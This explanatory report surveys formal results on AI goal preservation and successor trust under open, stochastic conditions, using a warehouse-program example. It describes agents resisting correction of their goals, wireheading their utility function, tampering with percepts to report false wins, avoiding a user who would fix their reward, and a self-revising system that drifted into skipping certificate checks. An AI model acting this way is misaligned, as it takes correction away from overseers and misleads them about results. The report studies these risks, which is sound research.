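# What survives of formal goal-preservation results once environments are open and stochastic

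## What is goal preservation, and what makes a world open?

Goal preservation means that an agent has no reason to replace its goals, even when it can. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, and this report concerns agents that can alter their own program. Decision theorists and AI researchers have proved theorems about such agents, some showing that a rational agent will leave its goals alone and others that it can justify trusting the successors it builds. Most of the proofs assume that the agent's model of the world is complete and correct. Real environments are open, meaning that events, mechanisms or people missing from that model can affect the result. They are also stochastic, meaning that the same action can lead to different outcomes with certain probabilities.

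An agent's goals can change even when it has no reason to change them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys AI systems that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows, and sometimes to the procedure that produces the changes. It describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on one such system, Hyperagents. Some practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, and in response the component that makes the revisions added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of revision on a clean benchmark. This could happen without anyone preferring insecure code. Such drift falls largely outside the theorems, which concern what an agent would choose.

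### An agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose a program manages a warehouse. It sends robots to shelves, orders stock and books trucks, and it reads scans, sensor data and messages from suppliers. Its designers gave it the single goal of shipping orders on time. At night it may rewrite any part of its own code.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines precise terms for such a case. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors report next. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history. A utility function gives each possible history a number for how well it meets the goal. In the paper, each step gets a score s between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The total is s₁ +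 γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The agent also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. The paper's model takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each percept that might follow. The expected utility of a policy is the average total score over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

When a program can modify itself, each of its actions has two parts. The warehouse program chooses an outward move, such as sending robot 12 to aisle 4, and the policy that will choose the next move. It can keep its current policy or choose a different one, in which case the program that acts next is called its successor. A separate program that it builds to take over the work is also called a successor.

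Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification on this definition. Suppose the program discovers that Mondays are busy and shifts its robots accordingly. It is still following the same policy, because a policy already specifies what to do after every history, including histories with busy Mondays. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly limits self-modification to changes in the components that govern the agent's own learning and decision-making. Accidental changes to the policy do count. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy regardless of what the rover was trying to do.

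Their framework also assumes modification-independence, which means that what the world does next depends on the agent's outward actions and not on how it has rewritten itself. In the warehouse, the scanner readings depend on where the robots went, not on which version of the code sent them. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. It is much less reasonable outside a sealed building.

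### Why most goals favour their own survival

The best-known argument for goal preservation is informal and comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent ranks its options, including rewriting its goal, by how well they serve the goal it has now. A successor with a different goal will choose different actions, and those will usually serve the present goal less well, so the agent ranks rewriting the goal below leaving it alone.

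Suppose the warehouse program expects to ship 300,000 orders on time next year if it keeps its goal. It could replace that goal with saving electricity, but it forecasts that its successor would then idle half the robots and ship only 180,000 orders on time. The program judges the change by its current utility function, which gives electricity no weight, so it rejects the change because fewer orders would ship on time. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the conference presentation, adds that a change to the goal alters everything the system does from then on, so even a small mistake would do damage for as long as the system runs.

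Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restates the argument under the name "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent can change its subgoals and still preserve its final goal, as when a program stops filling aisle 4 first because aisle 6 turned out to be nearer the trucks.

Omohundro claimed the conclusion for almost all systems and listed exceptions in the talk. A utility function might refer to itself, as when it rewards the agent for storing a particular number where the utility function is stored. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent does better by deleting an unused part. Or an agent might add a desire for retaliation to its goals and show the new version to an opponent to deter an attack. Bostrom's list overlaps with this one and adds the case in which others have preferences about what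 the agent's goals should be. In every exception, the stored goal affects the outcome by some route other than the actions it produces, because it takes up space, somebody reads it, or the utility function refers to it directly. Modification-independence rules out most of those routes by assumption.

Southan, Ward and Semler raise a more radical objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They accept that keeping a goal normally makes it more likely to be fulfilled, but they deny that dropping the goal is irrational. The agent acts on the goal until it drops it and is not required to serve it afterwards, so it never fails to pursue a goal that it holds at the time. A reply in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong uses the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a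 button. According to the reply, Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and is choosing something that will prevent one.

The dispute is about whether an agent's present goal has authority over times when the agent will no longer hold it. For an agent that maximises the expected total of its present utility function, it does by construction, and Marian's critics are right about her. Southan, Ward and Semler have a stronger case against the broader claim that any rational agent must protect its goals just by being rational. The formal results concern agents whose definition specifies how they judge the future, so the objection doesn't invalidate the proofs, but it narrows the class of agents they describe.

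Goal preservation is not always desirable. If the warehouse's designers wrote the goal badly, they will want to correct it, and a program that tries to keep its goal has a reason to resist them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from this problem and treats the tendency to keep a goal as a by-product of pursuing it, one that designers can remove by constructing the goal differently.

### Two kinds of formal result

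One family of theorems formalizes Omohundro's argument. Each proof fixes a class of agents, a class of world models and a set of permitted rewrites, then shows that an agent choosing optimally gains nothing, by its original utility function, from adopting other goals. Everitt and colleagues proved such a result for agents that foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by their present goal. The result concerns an agent's incentives, and it assumes rather than proves that an agent such as a warehouse program can work out what each rewrite would do.

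The other family concerns successor trust, an agent's justified belief that a successor will serve its goals even though the agent cannot predict the successor's exact actions. Exact prediction is usually out of reach because a successor worth building is usually better at something than its builder. If the warehouse program could predict every move of an improved route planner, it would hardly need the planner. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this problem Vingean reflection in a technical report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015). The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could reasonably believe that it was trying to win and going about it effectively.

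This trust has to carry over from one generation to the next. In tiling, agents of one design approve successors of the same design, which approve theirs in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. The procedure that decides whether a proposed change goes ahead is called an acceptance test. Acceptance tests based on proof face the Löbian obstacle, which concerns a reasoner's trust in its own proofs and is discussed later. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubts that successor trust needs a special theory. He argues that how good things will be if the successor exists is one more quantity to estimate, and that an agent with the right goal and good estimates will weigh it correctly. This is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on the quality of the estimates, which is in doubt in an open world.

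### From known odds to actors who respond

In the simplest textbook case, the warehouse program can predict exactly what each action will do. Real warehouses differ from this case in four ways, but only two of those differences make the world open.

Chance with known odds is the mildest case. The truck from the port arrives late one morning in ten, and the program's model uses the correct figure. The program is evaluating a new dispatch rule. The current rule gets 900 orders out on time every day. The new one gets out 950 when the truck is punctual and 700 when it is late, which averages 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 700 = 925. The program cannot predict whether the truck will be late tomorrow, but it has enough information to compare the rules by expected utility.

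A program can also have a correct model but not know some of the facts within it. Suppose a new conveyor belt jams on either 1 percent or 5 percent of its runs. The program does not know which, but it considers both rates possible, and one of them is true. It can learn by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence and then rescales. Starting from even odds, 5 jams in 100 runs raise the probability of the 5 percent hypothesis to about 98 percent. Here the program gives the true environment some probability at the outset, a condition that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls by its standard name, realizability. The starting odds matter too. When no single set of odds is justified, economists and statisticians speak of Knightian uncertainty and often represent it by a set of probability distributions.

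A world with both of these features can still be closed. A world is closed if the world model lists everything that can affect the result, and that list can include chance events. Stochasticity is therefore a milder problem than openness. The framework of Everitt and colleagues includes chance from the start, since its world model returns probabilities and its agent maximises an average. Chance does make some things harder, such as proving that a successor will succeed when the most anyone can show is that it probably will, but the agent still has probabilities to reason with.

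Problems arise when none of the models an agent considers is true, which is called misspecification. Suppose the belt's jams depend on the temperature in the loading bay, but every hypothesis on the program's list assumes a constant rate. A mild month moves its estimate towards 1 percent, a cold one moves it back towards 5, and more data may not settle it. Demski and Garrabrant list several possible failures: the agent's probabilities can swing forever or stop matching actual frequencies, its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and it can misidentify what causes what. A program that rewrites itself might therefore approve a rewrite that runs the belts mainly at night, when the bay is coldest, because nothing in its model connects the hour to the jams.

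Demski and Garrabrant argue that the list will never be complete, even if somebody adds temperature. They contrast a man playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, and a full model of that environment would have to include a full model of the agent. The warehouse program runs on computers in the building it manages, so its model has to leave something out, and the program has no way of marking what is missing.

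Actors who respond to the agent create a different problem. A supplier notices that the program reorders packing tape whenever stock falls to 200 rolls, and raises the price when stock gets to 210. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will read the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if both players can predict each other better than chance. Game theorists avoid it by having each player choose every move with probability one third, but this gives the players knowledge of each other's behavior that they would otherwise have to learn. So adding hypotheses may not be enough. The assumption that the list includes the true hypothesis is at least consistent for a jamming belt, but it can contradict itself when agents model one another.

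Responsive actors also threaten modification-independence. If the supplier can read the program's code, rewriting that code changes the prices the program faces before it takes any outward action. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds payment and threats as other ways actors can influence a system's goals. For example, a system short of resources might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals. Someone might also edit the code directly, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude from their model.

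### What it means for a result to survive

A theorem proved for a closed world may still hold in an open one because its proof never used the assumption that failed. Or it may hold only with an added premise, such as that no supplier can read the warehouse program's code. The mathematics is still sound in that case, but someone has to check the premise, which in this example is a job for a security engineer.

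In other cases the guarantee weakens from "the program never adopts a rewrite that serves its goal worse" to a bound on loss, such as "an adopted rewrite reduces on-time orders by at most 20 a day on average, provided the model's probabilities are off by no more than a stated amount". How reassuring this is depends on the size of the bound and how often the program rewrites itself. If each rewrite may reduce on-time orders by 20 a day, 30 rewrites may reduce them by 600, out of a daily 900.

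Sometimes nothing survives. Someone may have found a counterexample, a case in which a rational agent does have reason to change its goals. Or the old proof may no longer work and nobody has found another, in which case we don't know whether the goals are safe from change.

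## Does chance alone give an agent reason to change its goals?

Chance alone gives an agent no reason to change its goals if it foresees what its rewrites will do and judges them by its present goal. The proof by Everitt and colleagues already allows for a stochastic environment, so it still holds when, for example, trucks arrive late at random. Their paper also describes agents that rewrite themselves eagerly or carelessly, and bad luck can determine whether the eager ones change their goals.

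### Three ways to value a rewrite

In a second version of Everitt and colleagues' model, an action picks the next utility function instead of the next policy, and the successor then acts optimally for that function. The two versions are nearly interchangeable because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any rewrite at any step. They reason that if even this agent makes no harmful rewrites, an agent with fewer possible rewrites won't either.

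The agent's choice depends on how it values each action. Let h be the history so far and h⁺ the history after the next action and percept. The agent has a utility function u and a policy π, which its action may replace with u′ and π′. E is the average over possible next percepts, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and V(h⁺, π) is the value of continuing from h⁺ under policy π.

| Agent | Value of an action after history h | Attitude to rewrites | Main danger |
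|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h⁺) + γV(h⁺, π)] | Seeks them | Cares only about surviving with an empty goal |
| Ignorant | E[u(h⁺) + γV(h⁺, π)] | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | E[u(h⁺) + γV(h⁺, π′)] | Avoids harmful ones | Resists correction |

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The other two agents score the whole future with their present utility function. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewritten successor will behave differently.

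The warehouse program, a realistic agent, refused to switch to saving electricity because on-time orders would fall from 300,000 to 180,000 a year. A hedonistic version would score the coming year by the electricity saved. An ignorant version would forecast 300,000 on-time orders with or without the rewrite, because it assumes its present policy will keep running the building.

For a hedonistic agent, the best rewrite is a utility function that always returns 1 (Everitt and colleagues, Theorem 14). Every step then gets the highest possible score, and the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it make this change. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer needs to win. A realistic agent doesn't use it, because its successor would win fewer games. The realistic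 agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since the theorems cover changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that the function scores.

Chance does matter to a hedonistic agent. If the warehouse program were certain to score 1 at every step, keeping its goal would be worth 10, and the constant function would offer no improvement. If random delays lower its average score to 0.9, keeping the goal is worth only 9, so the program gains by switching to the constant function.

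This bears on Southan, Ward and Semler's argument that dropping a goal is not irrational. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter suggested that the argument was essentially Theorem 14. One of the paper's authors replied that their argument does not concern hedonistic agents or predict that AIs will change their goals. Southan and colleagues also do not say that agents try to minimise their failures at whatever goals they hold at the time. An agent that did so would have a reason to drop any goal it might fail at through bad luck, and would behave much like a hedonistic agent.

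Theorem 15 shows that if two policies make the same outward moves and differ only in one rewrite, an ignorant agent gives them the same value. It may therefore install a broken successor without expecting any loss. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers treated agent and world as strictly separate. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a general learning agent, fits that description. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* as taking its own policy to be fixed, whatever happens in the environment.

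The fault also appears in ordinary learning algorithms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment in which an agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 points and can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. The Q-learning algorithm estimates how well the agent could do by acting perfectly from each position, so it values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin afterwards. Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates how well the agent does with its actual behaviour, and learns that drinking leads to poor results. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) proves that generalised versions of the two algorithms converge to different objectives, which respond differently when something alters the agent's actions.

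### Why chance does not tempt a realistic agent

The main result, Theorem 16, concerns an agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic formula. At every later step, whatever the agent has perceived and however many times it has rewritten itself, its current policy picks an action that is as good by the original utility function as the one π₁ would have picked.

The proof is by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose Tuesday's policy in the warehouse is also optimal, and one of its options is to install a successor for Wednesday that would choose badly after one possible percept, a report that the loading bay has flooded. It could instead make the same outward move on Tuesday and install π₁ for Wednesday. π₁ does strictly better than the faulty successor after a flood report and at least as well after any other percept, so its average over all percepts is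 strictly higher. An optimal policy does not choose the option with the lower average, so Wednesday's policy must also be optimal. The same argument then applies to Thursday.

Chance enters through that average. Everitt and colleagues require the agent to give every percept a positive probability, however small, a condition called full support. If the program assigned zero probability to a flood, a successor that wrecked the warehouse in a flood could look exactly as good as π₁, and this step of the proof would fail.

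The paper's appendix shows more directly why an agent gains nothing by changing its goal. For every policy that rewrites itself, there is a policy that chooses only outward moves and produces the same outward events with the same probabilities, so it has the same value. The agent can therefore keep its present goal and still do anything a successor with a different goal might do, including adapt to good or bad luck, since a policy already specifies what to do after every history.

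A numerical example shows what happens when the rewrite itself is a gamble. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the warehouse program earns an average score of 0.9 at each step if it keeps its goal. The total is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If it switches to saving electricity, its successor earns only 0.2 a step by the original goal, for a total of 2. In the 2016 model a chosen rewrite always takes effect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general model in which goals change with certain probabilities. So suppose the switch succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the program as it was. Attempting it is worth

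p × 2 + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 7p.

An attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth 5.5, and one with a 10 percent chance is worth 8.3. A lower chance of success reduces the expected loss, but the attempt is never worth more than 9.

*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a similar comparison to define when a goal gives an agent reason to change it, and also covers changes that may not happen. If a future with a changed goal is worth more than the same future with the goal kept, both judged by the present goal, the definition lowers the first value to equal the second. If this adjustment alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change its goal. In the warehouse example, the future with the changed goal is worth 2 and the one with the goal kept is worth 9, so no adjustment is needed.

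Chance can, however, give a realistic agent reason to put its goal at risk. Suppose a software update would add 0.5 to the program's expected total but has probability p of corrupting its goal, with the same loss of 7. The program should install the update if 0.5 is greater than 7p, that is, if p is below about 7 percent. Its expected total would be higher still if the update carried no risk of corruption. But if the program takes many such risks, it will probably lose its goal eventually.

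### One safe policy or all of them

An earlier result has a similar conclusion but a weaker guarantee. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines an agent that, like the realistic one, values a rewrite by what the new policy would go on to do. Hibbard proved that this agent never replaces its policy, assuming a constant discount γ and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. He also added a rule that the agent keeps its present policy if that is tied for the best option, because he saw little point in making the effort to rewrite for no improvement.

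The result depends heavily on Hibbard's rule that an agent leaves itself unchanged when rewriting itself would be no better. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone, which is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees a tie between every rewrite and no rewrite, so Hibbard's rule would keep it from changing. Without the rule, it might install anything. Under Theorem 16, every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe, however the agent breaks ties. This is a considerable improvement for a designer, who no longer has to make sure that the agent ends up with the right one of several equally good policies.

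However, Theorem 16 uses a looser idea of what stays the same. It preserves how well the agent's actions serve the original goal, but the stored goal itself may change. The theorem permits rewrites that do no harm by the original utility function, such as a faster program that makes the same choices. It even permits a new utility function, provided that the successor's actions remain optimal by the old one. For example, the warehouse program could halve every score in its utility function without changing any decision.

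### What the theorem assumes

Modification-independence is the most visible assumption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later divided it into three parts. A change to the agent's goal must not directly affect the state of the world, the stored goal must carry no information about what will happen next in the world, and the goal must not assign value to which goal the agent has in future. The assumption can fail when a supplier can read the program's code.

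The agent must also know what each rewrite will do. In the model, choosing a rewrite means choosing the exact policy that will act next. *AI Safety Gridworlds* likewise says that the earlier proofs cover direct rewrites with predictable effects. It describes actions whose effects on the agent are initially unknown as mostly unexplored, and Everitt and colleagues call studying them an important next step. Sarsa can learn to avoid the whisky because it gets to try again after a bad episode, but an agent that damages its own goal may have no later attempt to apply what it learned.

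The proof requires exact optimisation. Suppose a successor would lose 5 units of value after a flood report, and the probability of a flood is 1 in 10,000. With γ at 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 5/10,000 = 0.00045. The agent must notice this difference, but a program that estimates values to the nearest 0.001 would treat the faulty successor as equal to a sound one. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the same basic model to imperfect agents. Unlimited computing power also removes the usual reason for self-improvement, which is to think better or faster. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a version of AIXI that can reason about itself as part of its environment, but they consider it unclear how this version would treat repeated self-improvement, because it too has unlimited computing power.

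Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected utility under its own beliefs. They acknowledge that this makes the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". If the program thinks floods are much rarer than they are, the theorem still holds, but the warehouse may do badly. The program also cannot recognise a better prediction model by using its old one to forecast the results. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), makes this point and repeats his theorem for agents that have unlimited resources and are separate from their environment. In his framework, an agent improves its predictions by learning from its past observations, which does not count as a rewrite.

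Finally, the guarantee applies only to histories that the agent can reach by following its own choices. If the program always sends robot 12 to aisle 4 in a certain situation, its successor may have absurd instructions for what to do after sending the robot to aisle 7. Random percepts don't cause a problem, because the proof covers every percept sequence, but random errors in the agent's own actions can. If a hardware fault sends the robot to aisle 7, the guarantee no longer applies.

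Designers sometimes make an agent act at random so that it explores and can discover errors in its world model. This usually lowers expected utility in the short run, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It would then keep its goal but lose a way to find out that its beliefs are wrong.

### Losing a goal without wanting to

An agent can lose its goal even if it has no motive to change it. In the 2016 model, only the agent's own actions can change its policy or utility function, which rules out random memory errors and faulty disks. Hibbard acknowledged that a real agent might make a mistake or be unable to stop others from corrupting its implementation.

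Small risks add up over many steps. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.001 probability that an accident corrupts the goal. The probability that the goal lasts 1,000 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At one step a day, the warehouse program would more likely than not lose its goal within three years, even if it never preferred another. For a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 steps, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

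A realistic agent has a reason to prevent such accidents, but the reason may be weak. In the earlier example, the agent gets 0.9 a step before the corruption and 0.2 a step after it. When γ is 0.9, the risk of corruption lowers the value of the future from 9 to about 8.94. The agent would give up at most about 0.006 a step for perfect protection, because it gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away. When γ is 0.999, the same risk lowers the value from 900 to about 550, and the agent would give up as much as 0.35 a step. Both agents satisfy the theorem, but the one with the lower γ may rationally leave its goal exposed to an accident that will probably happen within 1,000 steps.

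Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the drawback of protecting a wrong goal with an agent that should bring diamonds to a goal area but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by walking onto certain tiles. An agent that simply maximises the reward it observes changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps gathering rocks. An ignorant agent neither avoids the user nor tampers with the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. They say the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the agent's goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

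## Why is it hard to prove a successor safe when outcomes are uncertain?

Everitt and colleagues assume their agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do. An agent without that knowledge has to work out a rewrite's effects before committing to it, and the strictest standard it can apply is mathematical proof. Proof is still possible when outcomes are random, because a theorem about probabilities is as certain as any other theorem. Problems arise when the agent's description of the world is wrong, or when the successor will reason and learn for itself.

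### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent of this sort on paper. The agent's initial program has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the environment by any ordinary method, good or bad. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the program it belongs to. It starts from axioms, statements accepted without proof, that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and the ways the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. The axioms can allow for chance, for example by stating only that the environment follows one of a set of probability distributions. The utility function can be the expected total of future reward.

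The searcher tries to find a candidate rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the present program at time t).

When the proof search succeeds, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The rewrite may even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses the same standard but doesn't require proof.

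The right-hand side of the inequality includes whatever the present program might find later by continuing to search. Suppose the warehouse program ships 900 orders a day on time and has found a rewrite that would average 925 but would delete the proof searcher. Over a year, the rewrite yields 365 × 925 = 337,625 orders. If the axioms imply that another week of searching would turn up a rule averaging 950, waiting yields 7 × 900 + 358 × 950 = 346,400. The machine can't prove the inequality, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this to any utility function a designer can formalise. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine adopts is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

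The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever adopt a rewrite. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. The agent may be able to prove that it should leave now, and it can plan the route later.

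A bigger limitation is that the theorem requires the axioms only to be consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, and false axioms can be consistent. For example, the dispatch rule described earlier gets out 950 orders when the truck from the port is punctual and 700 when it is late. If the axioms put the late rate at one morning in ten, the rule averages 925 and the proof is valid. If the truck is really late four mornings in ten, the average is 0.6 × 950 + 0.4 × 700 = 850, and the machine has given up 50 orders a day by relying on a valid proof. To draw any conclusion about the actual warehouse, we also need the axioms to be true.

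Experience won't necessarily expose the mistake either. Schmidhuber observes that if a system proves a prediction holds with a probability below 1, observations that differ from the prediction need not cause a contradiction. This is useful because a system that contains a contradiction can prove anything. But the truck could also be late 40 mornings in a row without contradicting the axiom that it is late one morning in ten.

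Designers can make their axioms more likely to be true by assuming less, but weaker axioms justify fewer rewrites. If the axioms put the late rate between 5 and 15 percent, the new rule averages at least 912.5 orders and the proof still holds. If they allow any rate up to 25 percent, the average could be as low as 887.5, and the machine has to keep the old rule.

Schmidhuber argues that formal proof makes sense in the uncertain real world because one can add the standard axioms of probability. This is a good answer to worries about chance, but it doesn't help with events that no axiom describes, such as a port strike.

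### Experience instead of proof

Thirteen years later Schmidhuber co-authored a much harsher assessment. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) argue in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* that in an environment as complex as the real world, the assumptions behind a proof will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete. Nobody knows what the system will do in a situation outside those assumptions. They call such proofs "worthless" for the system's role in its environment. They also doubt that a machine could find good rewrites through proofs, since it would need either an intractably long search or very powerful axioms, which would require designers with tremendous foresight. In a footnote they add that a system might perfectly optimise itself towards a utility function that was flawed from the start.

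They propose experience-based AI, or expai, which constantly modifies itself as it works by making very small additions to what is already there. Every change is tentative and reversible, and the system rates it as experience accumulates. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, describes how such a system must be taught. It starts from a small seed of code, and teachers test what it has understood before they move on to the next lesson. In the warehouse, an expai program might try the new dispatch rule at one loading dock for a month and drop it if late trucks caused a backlog, without needing to know the true late rate.

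The idea has a precedent in Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which periodically undid self-modifications that had not sped up the learner's intake of reward over its life so far. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older algorithm could only measure the usefulness of past changes. Expai has the same limitation. A month of trials reveals little about a flood that comes once in fifty years, and reversibility doesn't help if a change damages the part of the program that decides what to reverse. Steunebrink and colleagues build in drives that the system cannot delete, but they concede that careful implementation can't rule out a more elaborate bypass, such as the system altering its own hardware.

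The best reason for wanting proof anyway is that any risk recurring independently at every rewrite accumulates, as the risk of accidental corruption does. Proofs from true axioms don't accumulate risk this way because their conclusions are all true. This argument appears in the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper that made the problem of successor trust precise. The announcement recommends something like proof only for certain rewrites, such as changes to code that affects how the system represents its goals. It also predicts that early self-modification will take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment.

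The objection about incomplete assumptions seriously weakens a proof about trucks, but it matters much less for a proof that a new version of the code stores the goal unchanged. Steunebrink and colleagues allow that formal verification may suit parts of an expai system, though not the behaviour of the whole agent in the world. But a successor serves the goal through its behaviour, and a parent that wants to prove something about that behaviour faces an obstacle even when all its axioms are true.

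### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. T can encode proofs as numbers, so it can express statements about its own proofs, including the conditional "if T proves A, then A is true" for any statement A. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this conditional for every A. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, is that T can prove the conditional only when it can already prove A. When A is "0 = 1", the conditional is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

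The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then A", and suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L. Combining the two, T proves A.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
3. By the supposition, T can replace the ending and obtain "if T proves L, then A". This is L, so T has now proved L.
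4. Since T has proved L, it can also prove that it has done so, and A follows.

Suppose the warehouse program reasons in T and takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, the goal is achieved". It is considering whether to install a successor with the same goal, logic and rule for acting, but a faster way of coming up with actions. It must first prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. The successor's rule implies that it will do b only if T proves that b achieves the goal. To conclude that b achieves the goal, the program must also prove in T that if T proves b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal.

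The program would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, which is the work the successor was meant to avoid. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor has no flaws and is an exact copy of the program.

The obstacle disappears if the successor uses a weaker logic. Suppose T₁ is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₁ can then approve a successor that reasons in T. Adding a similar axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. But a program that starts with T₁₀ can approve only ten generations this way, each with a weaker logic than its parent. The last can't approve a successor like itself, so the design doesn't tile.

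Gödel machines have the same problem. Schmidhuber argues that no later rewrite can spoil an approved one, because the proof of the target theorem already accounts for all later rewrites. That is right if the machine finds the proof. But if the successor will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs, the machine has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor will have proved it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study agents with a very similar architecture and run into this obstacle. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the external world, such an agent can justify minor modifications that leave most of its design intact. The optimality theorem is still correct, but it may apply to few interesting rewrites.

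### Trusting a conclusion and trusting an agent

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that part of the obstacle has a fairly clean solution. Suppose a machine is allowed to open a valve only once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it can't infer from this that A is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line. The same limit applies to its own reasoning, because even if it has a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists, it still isn't allowed to open the valve.

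A new rule that a proof of "A is provable" permits whatever a proof of A permits would cover both cases, but Weaver describes two others that it misses. The machine may prove that every instance of a general statement is provable without being able to prove the general statement. Or it may prove "either A is true or A is provable", which ought to be enough to open the valve, without being able to prove either half.

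Weaver solves this by adding a predicate, "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". This restriction avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, and the enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Under what Weaver calls the box rule, the machine may take any action given "A is assertible" that it may take given A. This lets it open the valve in all four cases.

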